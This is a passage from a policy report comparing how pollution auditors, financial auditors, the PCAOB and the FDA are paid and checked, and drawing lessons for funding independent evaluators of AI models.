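The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays, although it is often treated as a test of that. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, cites it as showing that audits were more accurate when the audited firm did not pay, and concludes that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors. The trial's researchers raised the money for the payment pool themselves, so they did not test a pool funded by industry. They also did not test auditors whom the company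 pays but cannot choose, an arrangement that Britain's financial regulator can use for expert reviews. Either arrangement might have worked just as well with the same assignment and back-checks.

### Back-checking an AI evaluation

Pollution is unusually easy to check because two laboratories can sample the same outlet with the same equipment and compare their results with a legal limit. Two competent teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may honestly disagree because they chose different tasks or gave the model different tools. Back-checks would work best where a second team can rerun the same tests on the same version of the model. They would be much harder to apply to a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

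Back-checks also deter less when an auditor writes few reports. If each report has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a pollution auditor who falsifies 15 reports has a 96% chance of facing at least one, while an AI evaluator who writes three misleading reports has only a 49% chance. To raise the evaluator's chance to 96%, a scheme would have to back-check about two-thirds of the evaluator's reports.

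Random assignment would also need changes. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while very few organisations can evaluate frontier models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. That probably applies to evaluators who must learn how a developer's systems work.

### What Gujarat kept

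The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, had to approve any changes and did so only in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports that software has since assigned auditors across the state and that plants pay a fixed cost for their audits. Industry therefore pays for audits in the permanent scheme but doesn't choose the auditor or set the fee.

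3ie found that, as of 2019, the back-checks had stopped and board officials were scrutinising reports themselves instead of hiring academics to repeat measurements on site. Nobody gave a reason, but 3ie suggested that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might be responsible. If auditors did resist the back-checks, that supports the call by Brundage and colleagues to change how AI auditors are paid before the sector grows much larger.

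India's national auditor, the CAG, later examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG of India's *Other important issues* describes air measurements that did not match the board's inspections or continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated the total air pollution released, and five of those calculations were wrong. The board had not asked the pollution auditors about the missing figures. The board was also short-staffed, having lost 223 of its 728 posts in 2018.

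These reports covered power stations, refineries and other industries as well as textiles, so they do not show whether the trial's gains lasted. The errors look more like carelessness than favours to clients, but they fit the rating industry's warning that quality would suffer under assignment.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh also considered versions of the scheme, but neither state had adopted one by 2019. In August 2025, the national Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules requiring random assignment of environmental auditors. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties. The proponent is the company behind the project, so this wording may let companies choose their own auditors.

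The new rules also forbid auditors from disclosing a project's confidential information without permission. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, said in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* that audit findings in India rarely become public. Back-checks are more important when the public can't see the findings.

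### Who pays for factory inspections

Many international brands require their suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as working conditions, and send private auditors to check. Either the brand or the supplier pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid.

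This agrees with the Gujarat results, in a different industry and across many countries. But the study did not randomly assign who paid, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories. It also counted reported violations, with no back-checks to test whether the reports were accurate. A brand that pays may also choose the auditor, which would make the effect of payment as hard to isolate as it was in Gujarat.

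The inspection data also suggest influences on auditors that funding rules don't address. Audit teams recorded fewer violations when they had less training or experience, were all men, or had visited the supplier before. Repeat visits might find fewer problems because the supplier had fixed them, or because the auditors had grown friendly with the managers. Gujarat's original scheme required qualified auditors and limited repeat audits, but false reports were still common. Training and rotation may help auditors who want to be accurate, but they were not enough in Gujarat while plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements.

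Competition did not make Gujarat's audits reliable either. Auditors competed hard on price, and the cheapest way to produce a clean report was to skip the measurements. Becker and Milbourn found a similar problem in credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, but they doubt this is enough without oversight by a regulator.

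## Company auditors: fee caps and an overseer funded by a levy

Companies listed on a stock exchange choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did. A financial auditor checks whether the accounts that managers prepare fairly show the company's profits and debts. Investors rely on that check, and having the company buy it for all of them avoids the free-riding that undermined subscriptions to credit ratings. The company also has its own reason to pay, because investors who distrust its accounts will want a higher return. The auditor also needs the company's cooperation to spend weeks examining its financial records.

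Shareholders usually appoint the auditor, but they vote on a candidate the board proposes. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the hiring decision to the audit committee, a group of directors who do not manage the company. That took the choice away from the managers whose figures the auditor checks, but left it inside the company. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) describes "the existing system whereby the auditee selects and pays the auditor" as a potential conflict of interest. It also mentions an exception in some member states, where cooperatives and savings banks cannot choose an auditor because the law gives the job to the audit association they belong to.

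### Enron's fees

Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work, such as tax advice and consulting. The other work more than doubled the income that Andersen could lose by falling out with Enron's managers. This does not prove that consulting fees corrupted the audit, since the $25 million audit fee alone was a strong reason to keep the client.

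The $52 million was also less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a cap like the 10% rule for rating agencies would not have come close to applying. The Houston office depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did, and the partners there who ran the audit had built their careers around the client. Andersen had far more to lose from a scandal than from Enron's departure, and it did lose its entire audit business in 2002, but the people deciding how hard to press Enron had different incentives from the firm.

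Congress responded mainly by restricting what auditors could sell. Sarbanes-Oxley bars them from providing their audit clients with services such as bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuations and internal auditing, because they would later have to check their own work. The audit committee must approve other services in advance, including most tax advice. The act did not cap the share of an auditor's income that one client may provide. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

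### What happens at 70% and at 15%

The EU regulation covers auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. It bans contingent fees for these audits, has its own list of forbidden services, and sets two numerical thresholds that measure different things.

The 70% rule limits how much permitted non-audit work an auditor can sell to a company it audits. Once the auditor has provided such services for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee from that client over the last three years. If the audit cost €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million, the average is €1.1 million and the auditor can charge up to €770,000 for these services in the fourth year. Services that the law requires do not count toward the cap. If a country allows it, its regulator can exempt an auditor for up to two years.

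The text of the 70% cap covers only services that the auditor or audit firm itself provides, whereas the ban on certain services applies to every firm in the auditor's international network. A sister firm abroad could therefore earn a great deal from the same client without those fees counting toward the cap. A rule for AI evaluators that counted only the fees of the unit signing the report would have the same gap.

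The 15% rule concerns the auditor's dependence on one client, and exceeding the threshold triggers a review before any limit applies. If a client has provided more than 15% of an auditor's fees in each of the last three years, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. The committee then considers whether a second auditor should review the work before the report comes out. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee, which is itself part of the client, decides whether the auditor is independent enough to continue, for at most two more years. An auditor can therefore spend about five years above the threshold.

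The international ethics code for accountants also sets its threshold at 15%. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the code, and national professional bodies adopt it. After two consecutive years above 15%, the auditor has to consider a review from outside the firm, and after five it normally has to resign. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code*, which took effect in December 2022, introduced the duty to resign. The revisions also forbid a firm to let other services influence its audit fee, so it should not underprice an audit in the hope of winning consulting work.

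| Rule | What it measures | First consequence | Final consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 70% | Permitted non-audit fees against the average audit fee from the same client | A limit on further non-audit work | The same limit, with a possible two-year exemption |
| EU, 15% | One client's share of the auditor's total fees, three years in a row | Disclosure to the audit committee, which considers a second review | Exit after at most two more years |
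| Ethics code, 15% | One client's share of the firm's total fees, two years in a row | Possible review from outside the firm | Resignation after five years |

A slow trigger makes sense for small auditors. A firm with €2 million in fees crosses the 15% line with a single €310,000 client, and an immediate ban would keep it from growing, as the SEC found with small rating agencies. In the meantime, a second review raises the chance of exposing a lenient audit (q in the earlier inequality). That protection does little at a large firm, whose biggest clients may never reach 15%. The code partly deals with this by asking accountants to weigh less mechanical factors too. In the Hong Kong version, set out in HKICPA's *Revisions to the Fee-Related Provisions of the Code* (2022), these include the client's significance to the individual partner or office. That factor would have covered Enron, but the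 code leaves the judgement to the firm.

### Whether higher fees buy softer audits

Most of the research is on going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers fear these warnings because they can deter lenders. If higher fees make auditors more lenient, struggling companies that pay their auditors more should receive fewer warnings.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant association between the chance of a warning and non-audit fees, audit fees or the total. The result held under several changes of method, including one that allowed for fees and opinions affecting each other. They attribute this to auditors fearing lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they value the extra income.

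Data on privately owned Norwegian companies show the same pattern. In tests covering between 17,390 and 433,176 company-years (one company observed for one year), auditors with high fees were no less likely to issue warnings or other critical opinions. Fee pressure should have been comparatively easy to detect in this setting.

*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* reports that manufacturers that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning, while non-audit fees made no clear difference. Higher fees may not make auditors more willing to issue warnings, because a company in serious trouble takes longer to audit, which could both raise the bill and uncover more reasons for a warning. The study's controls may not remove all of that effect.

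In a less reassuring result, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors were less likely to issue a going-concern warning when they earned more from non-audit services. These auditors may have been more lenient, or they may have been better informed, since accountants have long argued that other work for a client teaches auditors things that help in the audit. Counting warnings cannot show which explanation is right, because some warnings are false alarms.

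A null result also doesn't rule out a harmful effect. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that going-concern opinions and similar measures are too weak to detect one. Suppose a study covers 1,000 struggling companies, half of which pay high fees, and high fees suppress a fifth of the warnings, so that auditors warn 10% of the low-fee companies and 8% of the high-fee ones. At that sample size, a standard statistical test would find the difference significant only about one time in five.

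Opinions also reveal only part of an auditor's work. An audit catches a false figure only if the auditor both finds it and reports it. An auditor who wants to please a client can plan fewer checks and still report the findings honestly. An AI evaluator can do the same, perhaps more easily, because there are no settled rules on how many tests are enough.

The clearest signs of harm come from smaller audit firms, where one client can matter as much to the firm as Enron did to one office of its auditor. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the clients these firms depended on most had more abnormal accruals. These are unusual gaps between reported profit and cash received, and they can be a sign of manipulated accounts. The link disappeared after the act, but the act changed several things at once, including auditors' exposure to lawsuits and the inspection of their work, so it is unclear which changes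 caused the improvement.

This evidence against client payment is much weaker than that from credit ratings or Gujarat. A large audit firm with thousands of clients and a real risk of lawsuits may well resist pressure from a typical client. A specialist AI evaluator with a handful of possible clients looks more like the small firms, and it would need some substitute for the risk of lawsuits.

### An inspector that its payers cannot starve

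Before 2002 the American accounting profession largely supervised itself. The accountants' professional body funded the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the profession's own reviews of audit firms. In 2000 the professional body refused to pay for special reviews of whether the largest firms were independent of their clients, which blocked those reviews before they produced any findings.

Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but neither the companies nor the auditors can defund the PCAOB. Its inspections serve a similar purpose to Gujarat's back-checks, though inspectors mostly examine an auditor's files instead of redoing the audit.

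The board gets most of its income from a levy on listed companies, which are the customers of the audit firms it inspects. A smaller part comes from brokers and dealers. Audit firms also pay the board registration and annual fees, but under the US Code's *§7219. Funding* (2021), those fees reduce the amount the levy has to cover. The levy may not exceed the board's recoverable costs.

The board works out each company's bill as follows, according to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

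1. It takes the company's average monthly stock-market value over the previous calendar year. Companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing.
2. It counts investment funds at a tenth of their value, and only if they are worth more than $500 million.
3. It divides the company's figure by the total for all the companies and funds that pay.
4. It multiplies the result by the year's levy on listed companies and funds.

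The levy for 2026 was $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget board member salaries in historic move*. If the total in step 3 were $70 trillion (an invented round number), a company worth $70 billion would owe 0.1% of the levy, or $280,300. A company worth $700 million would owe about $2,800 and a fund with $70 billion about $28,000, and a bad inspection report would not change any of these sums.

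A company can dispute its classification or the calculation, but it cannot refuse to pay because it objects to the PCAOB. Interest of 6% a year starts 30 days after the invoice. More seriously, an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose levy is overdue, and a listed company needs audited accounts for its reports to the SEC. The PCAOB makes exceptions while a dispute is pending and for debts under $50, and it allows one short reprieve per bill for a company that urgently needs its audit report. A company that leaves the stock market after the PCAOB has calculated the year's bills still owes its levy.

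The board also has no financial reason to exaggerate what it finds, because its fines pay for scholarships for accounting students rather than its own budget. An overseer that kept its fines could come to rely on them. JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* puts the board's fines in auditing cases at $17.6 million in 2025.

The same law set up a levy for the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules. The PCAOB collects the levy for FASB and divides it by market value in the same way. Congress wanted FASB to have an "independent, stable source of funding" because companies and audit firms care a great deal about how the rules let them count profits. FASB may still sell publications and raise other money if the SEC judges that this does not threaten its independence. The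 SEC reviews FASB's levy every year, and PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC found the current one fair and reasonable. The SEC has more control over the PCAOB, whose whole budget it must approve.

### The government can still end the money

The levy protects the PCAOB from companies and auditors, but Congress can repeal it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have transferred the board's work to the SEC within a year and ended the levy. The vote on the whole bill was 215 to 214, as Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports. The bill used a special procedure, reserved for budget matters, that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, ruled on 19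 June that the PCAOB provision would need 60 votes, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025).

Supporters of abolishing the board could cite an official estimate that abolition would save $771 million. In a letter on the CFA Institute's website, academics and former board members called the saving illusory. The saving came from the extra tax that companies would pay if they kept the money they now spend on the levy, even though the budget office expected the SEC to charge similar fees. The board's costs had no effect on the federal deficit.

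The SEC can shrink the board without a vote in Congress. It gives the board guidance before the board drafts a budget, comments on the draft in a "passback" letter, and then votes on the final version (SEC, 2026, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*). For 2026 the budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the levy by more than 18% to $306 million. The board expected to have 817 staff at the end of the year, 47 fewer than a year earlier. In November the board adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% below the 2025 budget.

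By law, the levy that funds the board is not public money, and Congress does not have to appropriate it. The White House budget office has nonetheless applied sequestration, a system of automatic spending cuts, to the board's budget, holding back $20.6 million for 2026. The board gets the money a year later, so sequestration mostly delays its spending rather than cutting it.

There is a reasonable case for a check on the budget. A body that can bill companies without their consent has little reason to economise, and the companies cannot switch to a competitor. Peirce (2023), then an SEC commissioner, pointed out that the board's proposed 2024 budget was 41% higher than its 2019 budget and that the SEC was the only check on it. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, said in January 2026 that the levy "functions as a tax", according to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).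 But the power to limit the budget can also be used to punish an inspector for being strict, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a cut was made to save money or to punish.

The SEC also appoints the board's members. It has installed three new members and a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such changes often follow a change of administration. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. By August the board was planning to close its investor advocate's office, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). None of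 these changes depended on companies withholding money from the board.

Audit firms sometimes oppose lighter rules. In September 2026 they were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose if the SEC eased post-Enron audit rules (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). Compulsory checks give the firms that perform them a reason to defend the requirement, whether or not the checks are worth their cost. Legislators should expect AI evaluators to do the same once the law requires companies to hire them.

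The European Union leaves the funding of audit regulators to its member states. Its regulation requires that this funding be "free from any undue influence by statutory auditors or audit firms" but does not mention undue influence by governments.

### When the regulator picks the reviewer

The American levy pays for checks on auditors whom companies have already chosen. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can itself commission a compulsory review of a bank or other financial firm under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A "skilled person" carries out the review, typically an accountant, lawyer or consultant with relevant expertise.

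The firm can appoint the reviewer, subject to the FCA's approval, or the FCA can hire the reviewer directly and recover the cost from the firm. If the FCA hires the reviewer, the firm cannot choose who it is or end the contract. This needs no permanent fund and no levy on companies that have done nothing to attract attention.

It is also a tool for occasional use, because a regulator has to suspect a problem before it orders a review. The regulator also needs enough expertise to define the questions and recognise a poor answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar power for AI, but note that someone would have to define when a regulator could use it. Direct appointment would not remove every commercial pressure. A consultancy that reviews one bank for the FCA may hope to sell advice to that bank, or to its competitors, the following year. The Enron-era limits on selling other services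 would therefore still be useful, even though the company under review had no say in choosing its reviewer.

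## User fees at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States, and since 1992 it has charged them for its reviews. Like a British bank under a compulsory review, a drug company pays but cannot choose its reviewer. The drug industry has another kind of influence, because every five years its representatives negotiate with the FDA over what the fees will pay for.

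### The bargain of 1992

Before it charged fees, the FDA had too few reviewers to keep up with applications. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the average review in 1992 at more than 29 months. At that time, 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first. Delays cost companies money because their patents kept running while they waited, and patients with no other treatment could die before a drug was approved.

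The drug industry had opposed earlier fee proposals because the government could have used the money to replace tax funding instead of hiring reviewers. It accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) because the act reserved the fees for drug reviews and the FDA promised faster decisions in return.

The FDA's main promise is to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. In 2008, the deadline was ten months after submission for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one expected to improve treatment significantly, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Since 2012, the FDA has counted these months for most novel drugs from when it accepts the application for review, about two months after submission, so the full wait is about 12 months for a standard drug and eight for a priority drug.

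No law forces the FDA to meet these deadlines. The FDA sets them out in a "commitment letter" that goes to Congress with each renewal of the fees, and it would face an unhappy industry at the next negotiation if it missed them. A refusal counts as a decision, so the FDA can meet its goals without approving anything. A target for the share of applications approved would be more dangerous, because it would reward the FDA for giving its payers the answer they want. The Chamber moves toward such a target in its letter, where it complains that the FDA initially turns down too many applications that deserve approval and says it wants more of them to succeed at the first attempt.

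At first the FDA could spend the fees only on work between the submission of an application and the decision. This restriction was risky because an agency whose budget grows only for approving drugs may neglect to monitor them afterwards. *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes how Congress later let the fees also cover earlier stages of drug development and safety monitoring after approval. The fees still cannot pay for some work, such as reviewing advertising for drugs already on sale.

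### What companies pay

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the fees for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026:

| Fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Application that requires clinical data | $4,600,753 |
| Application that does not | $2,300,376 |
| Annual program fee for each approved product | $416,857 |

A company that has ten products subject to program fees and submits one application with clinical data owes about $8.8 million for the year. Different strengths of the same drug count as separate products, but a company pays at most five program fees per approved application.

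The company pays the application fee when it submits the application, and it is not entitled to a refund if the FDA rejects it. In practice, approving a drug makes almost no difference to the FDA's revenue, even though companies owe the program fee of more than $400,000 a year only on approved products, and that fee is meant to supply 80% of fee revenue. U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees* fixes the total fee revenue for the year by formula, and the FDA then sets the fees to raise that total. With about 2,800 products paying, an additional one mainly reduces the fee for each of the others by about 0.04%.

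The program fee also makes the FDA's income steadier. In fiscal year 2024, application fees came in 25% below forecast, but higher program fees made up almost all of the shortfall. An overseer that depended on payments for each review would have had to cut spending or hope for more applications.

Companies with drugs for rare diseases usually pay no application fee, and small companies can get a waiver for their first application. These and other exemptions covered about 43% of applications in fiscal year 2025, counting each half-fee application as half an application. Companies that pay the fee subsidise the exempt reviews.

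All fees go into a pool, so a company does not pay the people who review its drug. The FDA will not accept an application from a company with unpaid fees, and it can pursue the debt as a claim of the US government. A single drug company has only the first of the five powers that can come with paying. It cannot set the amount, choose the reviewer, end the funding or control publication.

In fiscal year 1993, the fees covered 7% of the cost of the drug-review program. By fiscal year 2025, they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The combined budget paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

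### The floor under public funding

Congress intended the fees to add to public funding and not to replace it. The law therefore contains a co-funding rule, with three conditions that apply every year:

1. Congress must give the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Otherwise the FDA must refund the fees.
2. Congress must specify in its annual spending law how much the FDA may collect in fees.
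3. The FDA must spend at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation.

The third condition requires the FDA to spend at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. It spent $148.0 million in 1997, and consumer prices had risen by a factor of about 1.94, so the floor for 2025 was $287.6 million. The FDA met the condition by spending $399.0 million of public money, $111.4 million more than required.

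The law imposes no penalty if public spending falls up to 3% below the floor. If the shortfall is between 3% and 5%, the FDA keeps its fees but must reduce a later year's fees by the part of the shortfall above 3%. For example, with a floor of $287.6 million, spending of $275 million would require a reduction of about $4 million. If the shortfall is more than 5%, the FDA may not use the fees.

The floor stops Congress from withdrawing all public money and leaving the industry to pay for everything. A cut below the floor would cost the FDA more than a billion dollars in fees, which deters anyone who wants drug reviews to continue. But the floor still allows large cuts. In 2025 the FDA could have spent 28% less public money on drug reviews and still met the third condition. Congress could have cut the FDA's appropriation for salaries and expenses by more than half without breaching the first.

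The floor on public spending does not limit the industry's share. The fees may not exceed the total cost of drug reviews, but they can grow, and have grown, much faster than public funding. If public spending had been exactly at the floor in 2025, the fees would have covered about 83% of the cost.

Under a dollar-for-dollar rule, the FDA could have matched its $399 million of public money with only $399 million in fees, leaving it with less than half of its actual drug-review budget. Congress would have had to provide another $480 million to keep the budget unchanged. Legislators who want to limit an overseer's dependence on industry need to set public funding as a share of the budget and be willing to pay that share as the work grows. A funding floor based on a new AI overseer's small first budget would soon be too low to limit that dependence.

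If public funding falls below the floor, the FDA loses its user fees, even though Congress decides how much public money it gets. A Congress that wanted to disable drug reviews could therefore cut public funding below the floor and deprive the FDA of the fees as well. The levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, does not have this weakness because it does not depend on a matching appropriation.

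### Faster reviews and drug safety

Reviews became much faster after 1992. KFF Health News reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The Chamber now puts the median at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. It also says that about 70% of new medicines are approved first in the United States. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but that difference can't explain such a large improvement.

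Some drugs would have reached patients sooner even without the fees, because Congress and the FDA also created several faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 used at least one such route or special designation. The average number of priority approvals more than doubled after the act.

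In *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005), Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the act. They concluded that the act had sped up approvals and found no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. This is only partly reassuring, because the FDA withdraws drugs so rarely that a moderate increase could easily go unnoticed, and many drugs with serious side effects stay on the market with stronger warnings.

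Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that, after the act, approvals bunched in the weeks just before a review deadline. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA requires on a label. Both estimates were very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

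The FDA said it could not reproduce the study's numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the study, however, only 28% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 2005 fell into the near-deadline group, so the two sides were evidently classifying drugs differently.

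Carpenter replied with a 151-page memo, new figures and his raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. In the revised data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

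Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap as large as the revised one would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But the argument over individual drugs was important, because if four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, and chance could easily produce that gap.

The deadline may also not be the cause. Reviewers probably finish easy cases early and spend longest on drugs with worrying data, which would put riskier drugs near the deadline even if nobody felt rushed. If that were the whole explanation, though, drugs approved after a missed deadline should be at least as risky as those approved just before it. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline,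 as well as signs that deadlines were cutting short the discussions late in a review. The link between deadlines and safety problems now looks fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), Mary Olson compared the length of each drug's review with the number of serious adverse reactions that doctors, patients and companies later reported to the FDA, and found more reports for drugs with faster reviews. Such reports depend on how many people take a drug and on how alert their doctors are, so they measure risk only roughly. The FDA also speeds up reviews of the drugs that seem most valuable, which often go to very sick patients. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but probably not remove them.

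Faster approval can save lives as well as endanger them. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the act had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Using worst-case assumptions about drugs that companies submitted under the act and later withdrew for safety reasons, they estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost. Subtracting that loss from the lowest estimate of the benefit leaves a net gain of about 84,000 years.

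Their upper limit on the harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with newly discovered risks. The study estimated the benefits by converting the economic value of earlier access into years of life, so the result depends on how well the price people pay for a drug reflects what it does for them. Berndt and Philipson worked on both favourable studies, so the two are less independent than studies by separate teams would be. The act still seems likely to have done more good than harm, because reviews that took more than two years did patients a lot of harm.

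### Separating money from deadlines

The act gave the FDA more staff, set deadlines for its decisions and made companies a major source of its income. Studies that compare the years before and after the act measure the combined effect of these changes. They can't show whether the FDA would have behaved differently if taxpayers had funded it and it had the same staff and deadlines.

More staff probably explain much of the extra speed. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that a larger FDA staff was associated with faster approvals, regardless of who funded it. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn later argued, according to Psychiatric Times, that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews efficient without adding to the safety risk.

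The evidence of harm mostly concerns deadlines. Drugs approved near a deadline have a different safety record from drugs approved at other times, but the same agency approved both with the same sources of income, so the funding source alone cannot explain the difference. Industry funding may still have contributed indirectly, because companies negotiated for the deadlines. However, an agency could adopt either industry fees or tight deadlines without the other.

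The effect of payment is harder to isolate at the FDA than at the credit-rating agencies. Standard & Poor's ratings rose when it began charging issuers, and there was no new deadline that could also explain the change. No study of the FDA has a similar before-and-after test of payment alone. But there is good reason to expect less bias at the FDA, because a harsh decision about one drug barely affects the agency's income, so p in the earlier inequality is close to zero for any single decision.

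The risk is greater for decisions that affect the whole industry, such as how much evidence the FDA requires before it approves a drug. Companies can press for looser standards together, and they take part in the negotiations when the fees come up for renewal. The studies of individual drugs would not detect this, because looser standards would affect both groups of drugs being compared.

An overseer of AI developers could take fees without promising a decision within a fixed number of days. If developers insisted on a deadline, the overseer could keep the right to extend it when new evidence appeared. If deadlines took effect before the fees had paid for enough trained reviewers, the overseer would have to rush from the start.

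### How other medicine regulators compare

Most large medicine regulators depend even more on industry than the FDA does. In a 2022 investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, titled *From FDA to MHRA*, Maryanne Demasi collected these figures from six of them:

| Regulator | Share of budget from industry |
|---|---|
| Australia | 96% |
| European Union | 89% |
| United Kingdom | 86% |
| Japan | 85% |
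| United States | 65% |
| Canada | 50.5% |

All six would have broken a 50% cap on industry's share of funding, though Canada only narrowly. Such a cap would therefore be much stricter than normal practice in medicine. That does not make it wrong, but its supporters would have to explain where the rest of the money would come from, since most governments have evidently found it difficult to provide.

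The share of the FDA's budget that comes from industry fees depends heavily on which programs are counted. Fees provided about 46% of the agency's budget in fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the agency also regulates food and many other products. That year, fees covered 44% of the medical-device program and 77% of the generic-drug program. For new prescription drugs, the figure was 77% in 2025. A cap on industry's share of the whole agency's budget would have allowed its drug reviewers to depend on companies for most of their funding. Similarly, a cap applied to Accenture's total income would not limit how much its AI evaluation unit depends on industry funding.

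The table cannot show whether a higher share makes a regulator more lenient, because these countries also differ in their laws, how they pay for medicines and how often companies apply to them first. For example, a regulator that reviews a drug a year after the FDA can look at what happened to American patients, so its decisions may be safer regardless of how it is funded.

### The renewal due in 2027

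The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, reports that the FDA and the industry held 127 negotiating sessions on its replacement. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists separate groups for subjects such as finance, manufacturing and safety after approval. Three of these groups met on 18 November 2025, and the finance group discussed "fixing fee loopholes".

Patients and consumers had a much smaller part. The FDA consulted their representatives in a separate series of meetings. The seventh was a half-hour video meeting on 20 May, at which staff confirmed that the talks with industry were over (FDA, 2026). The public can comment on the result, but in past renewals Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. The companies therefore have far more influence over the FDA's goals than over its decision on any particular drug.

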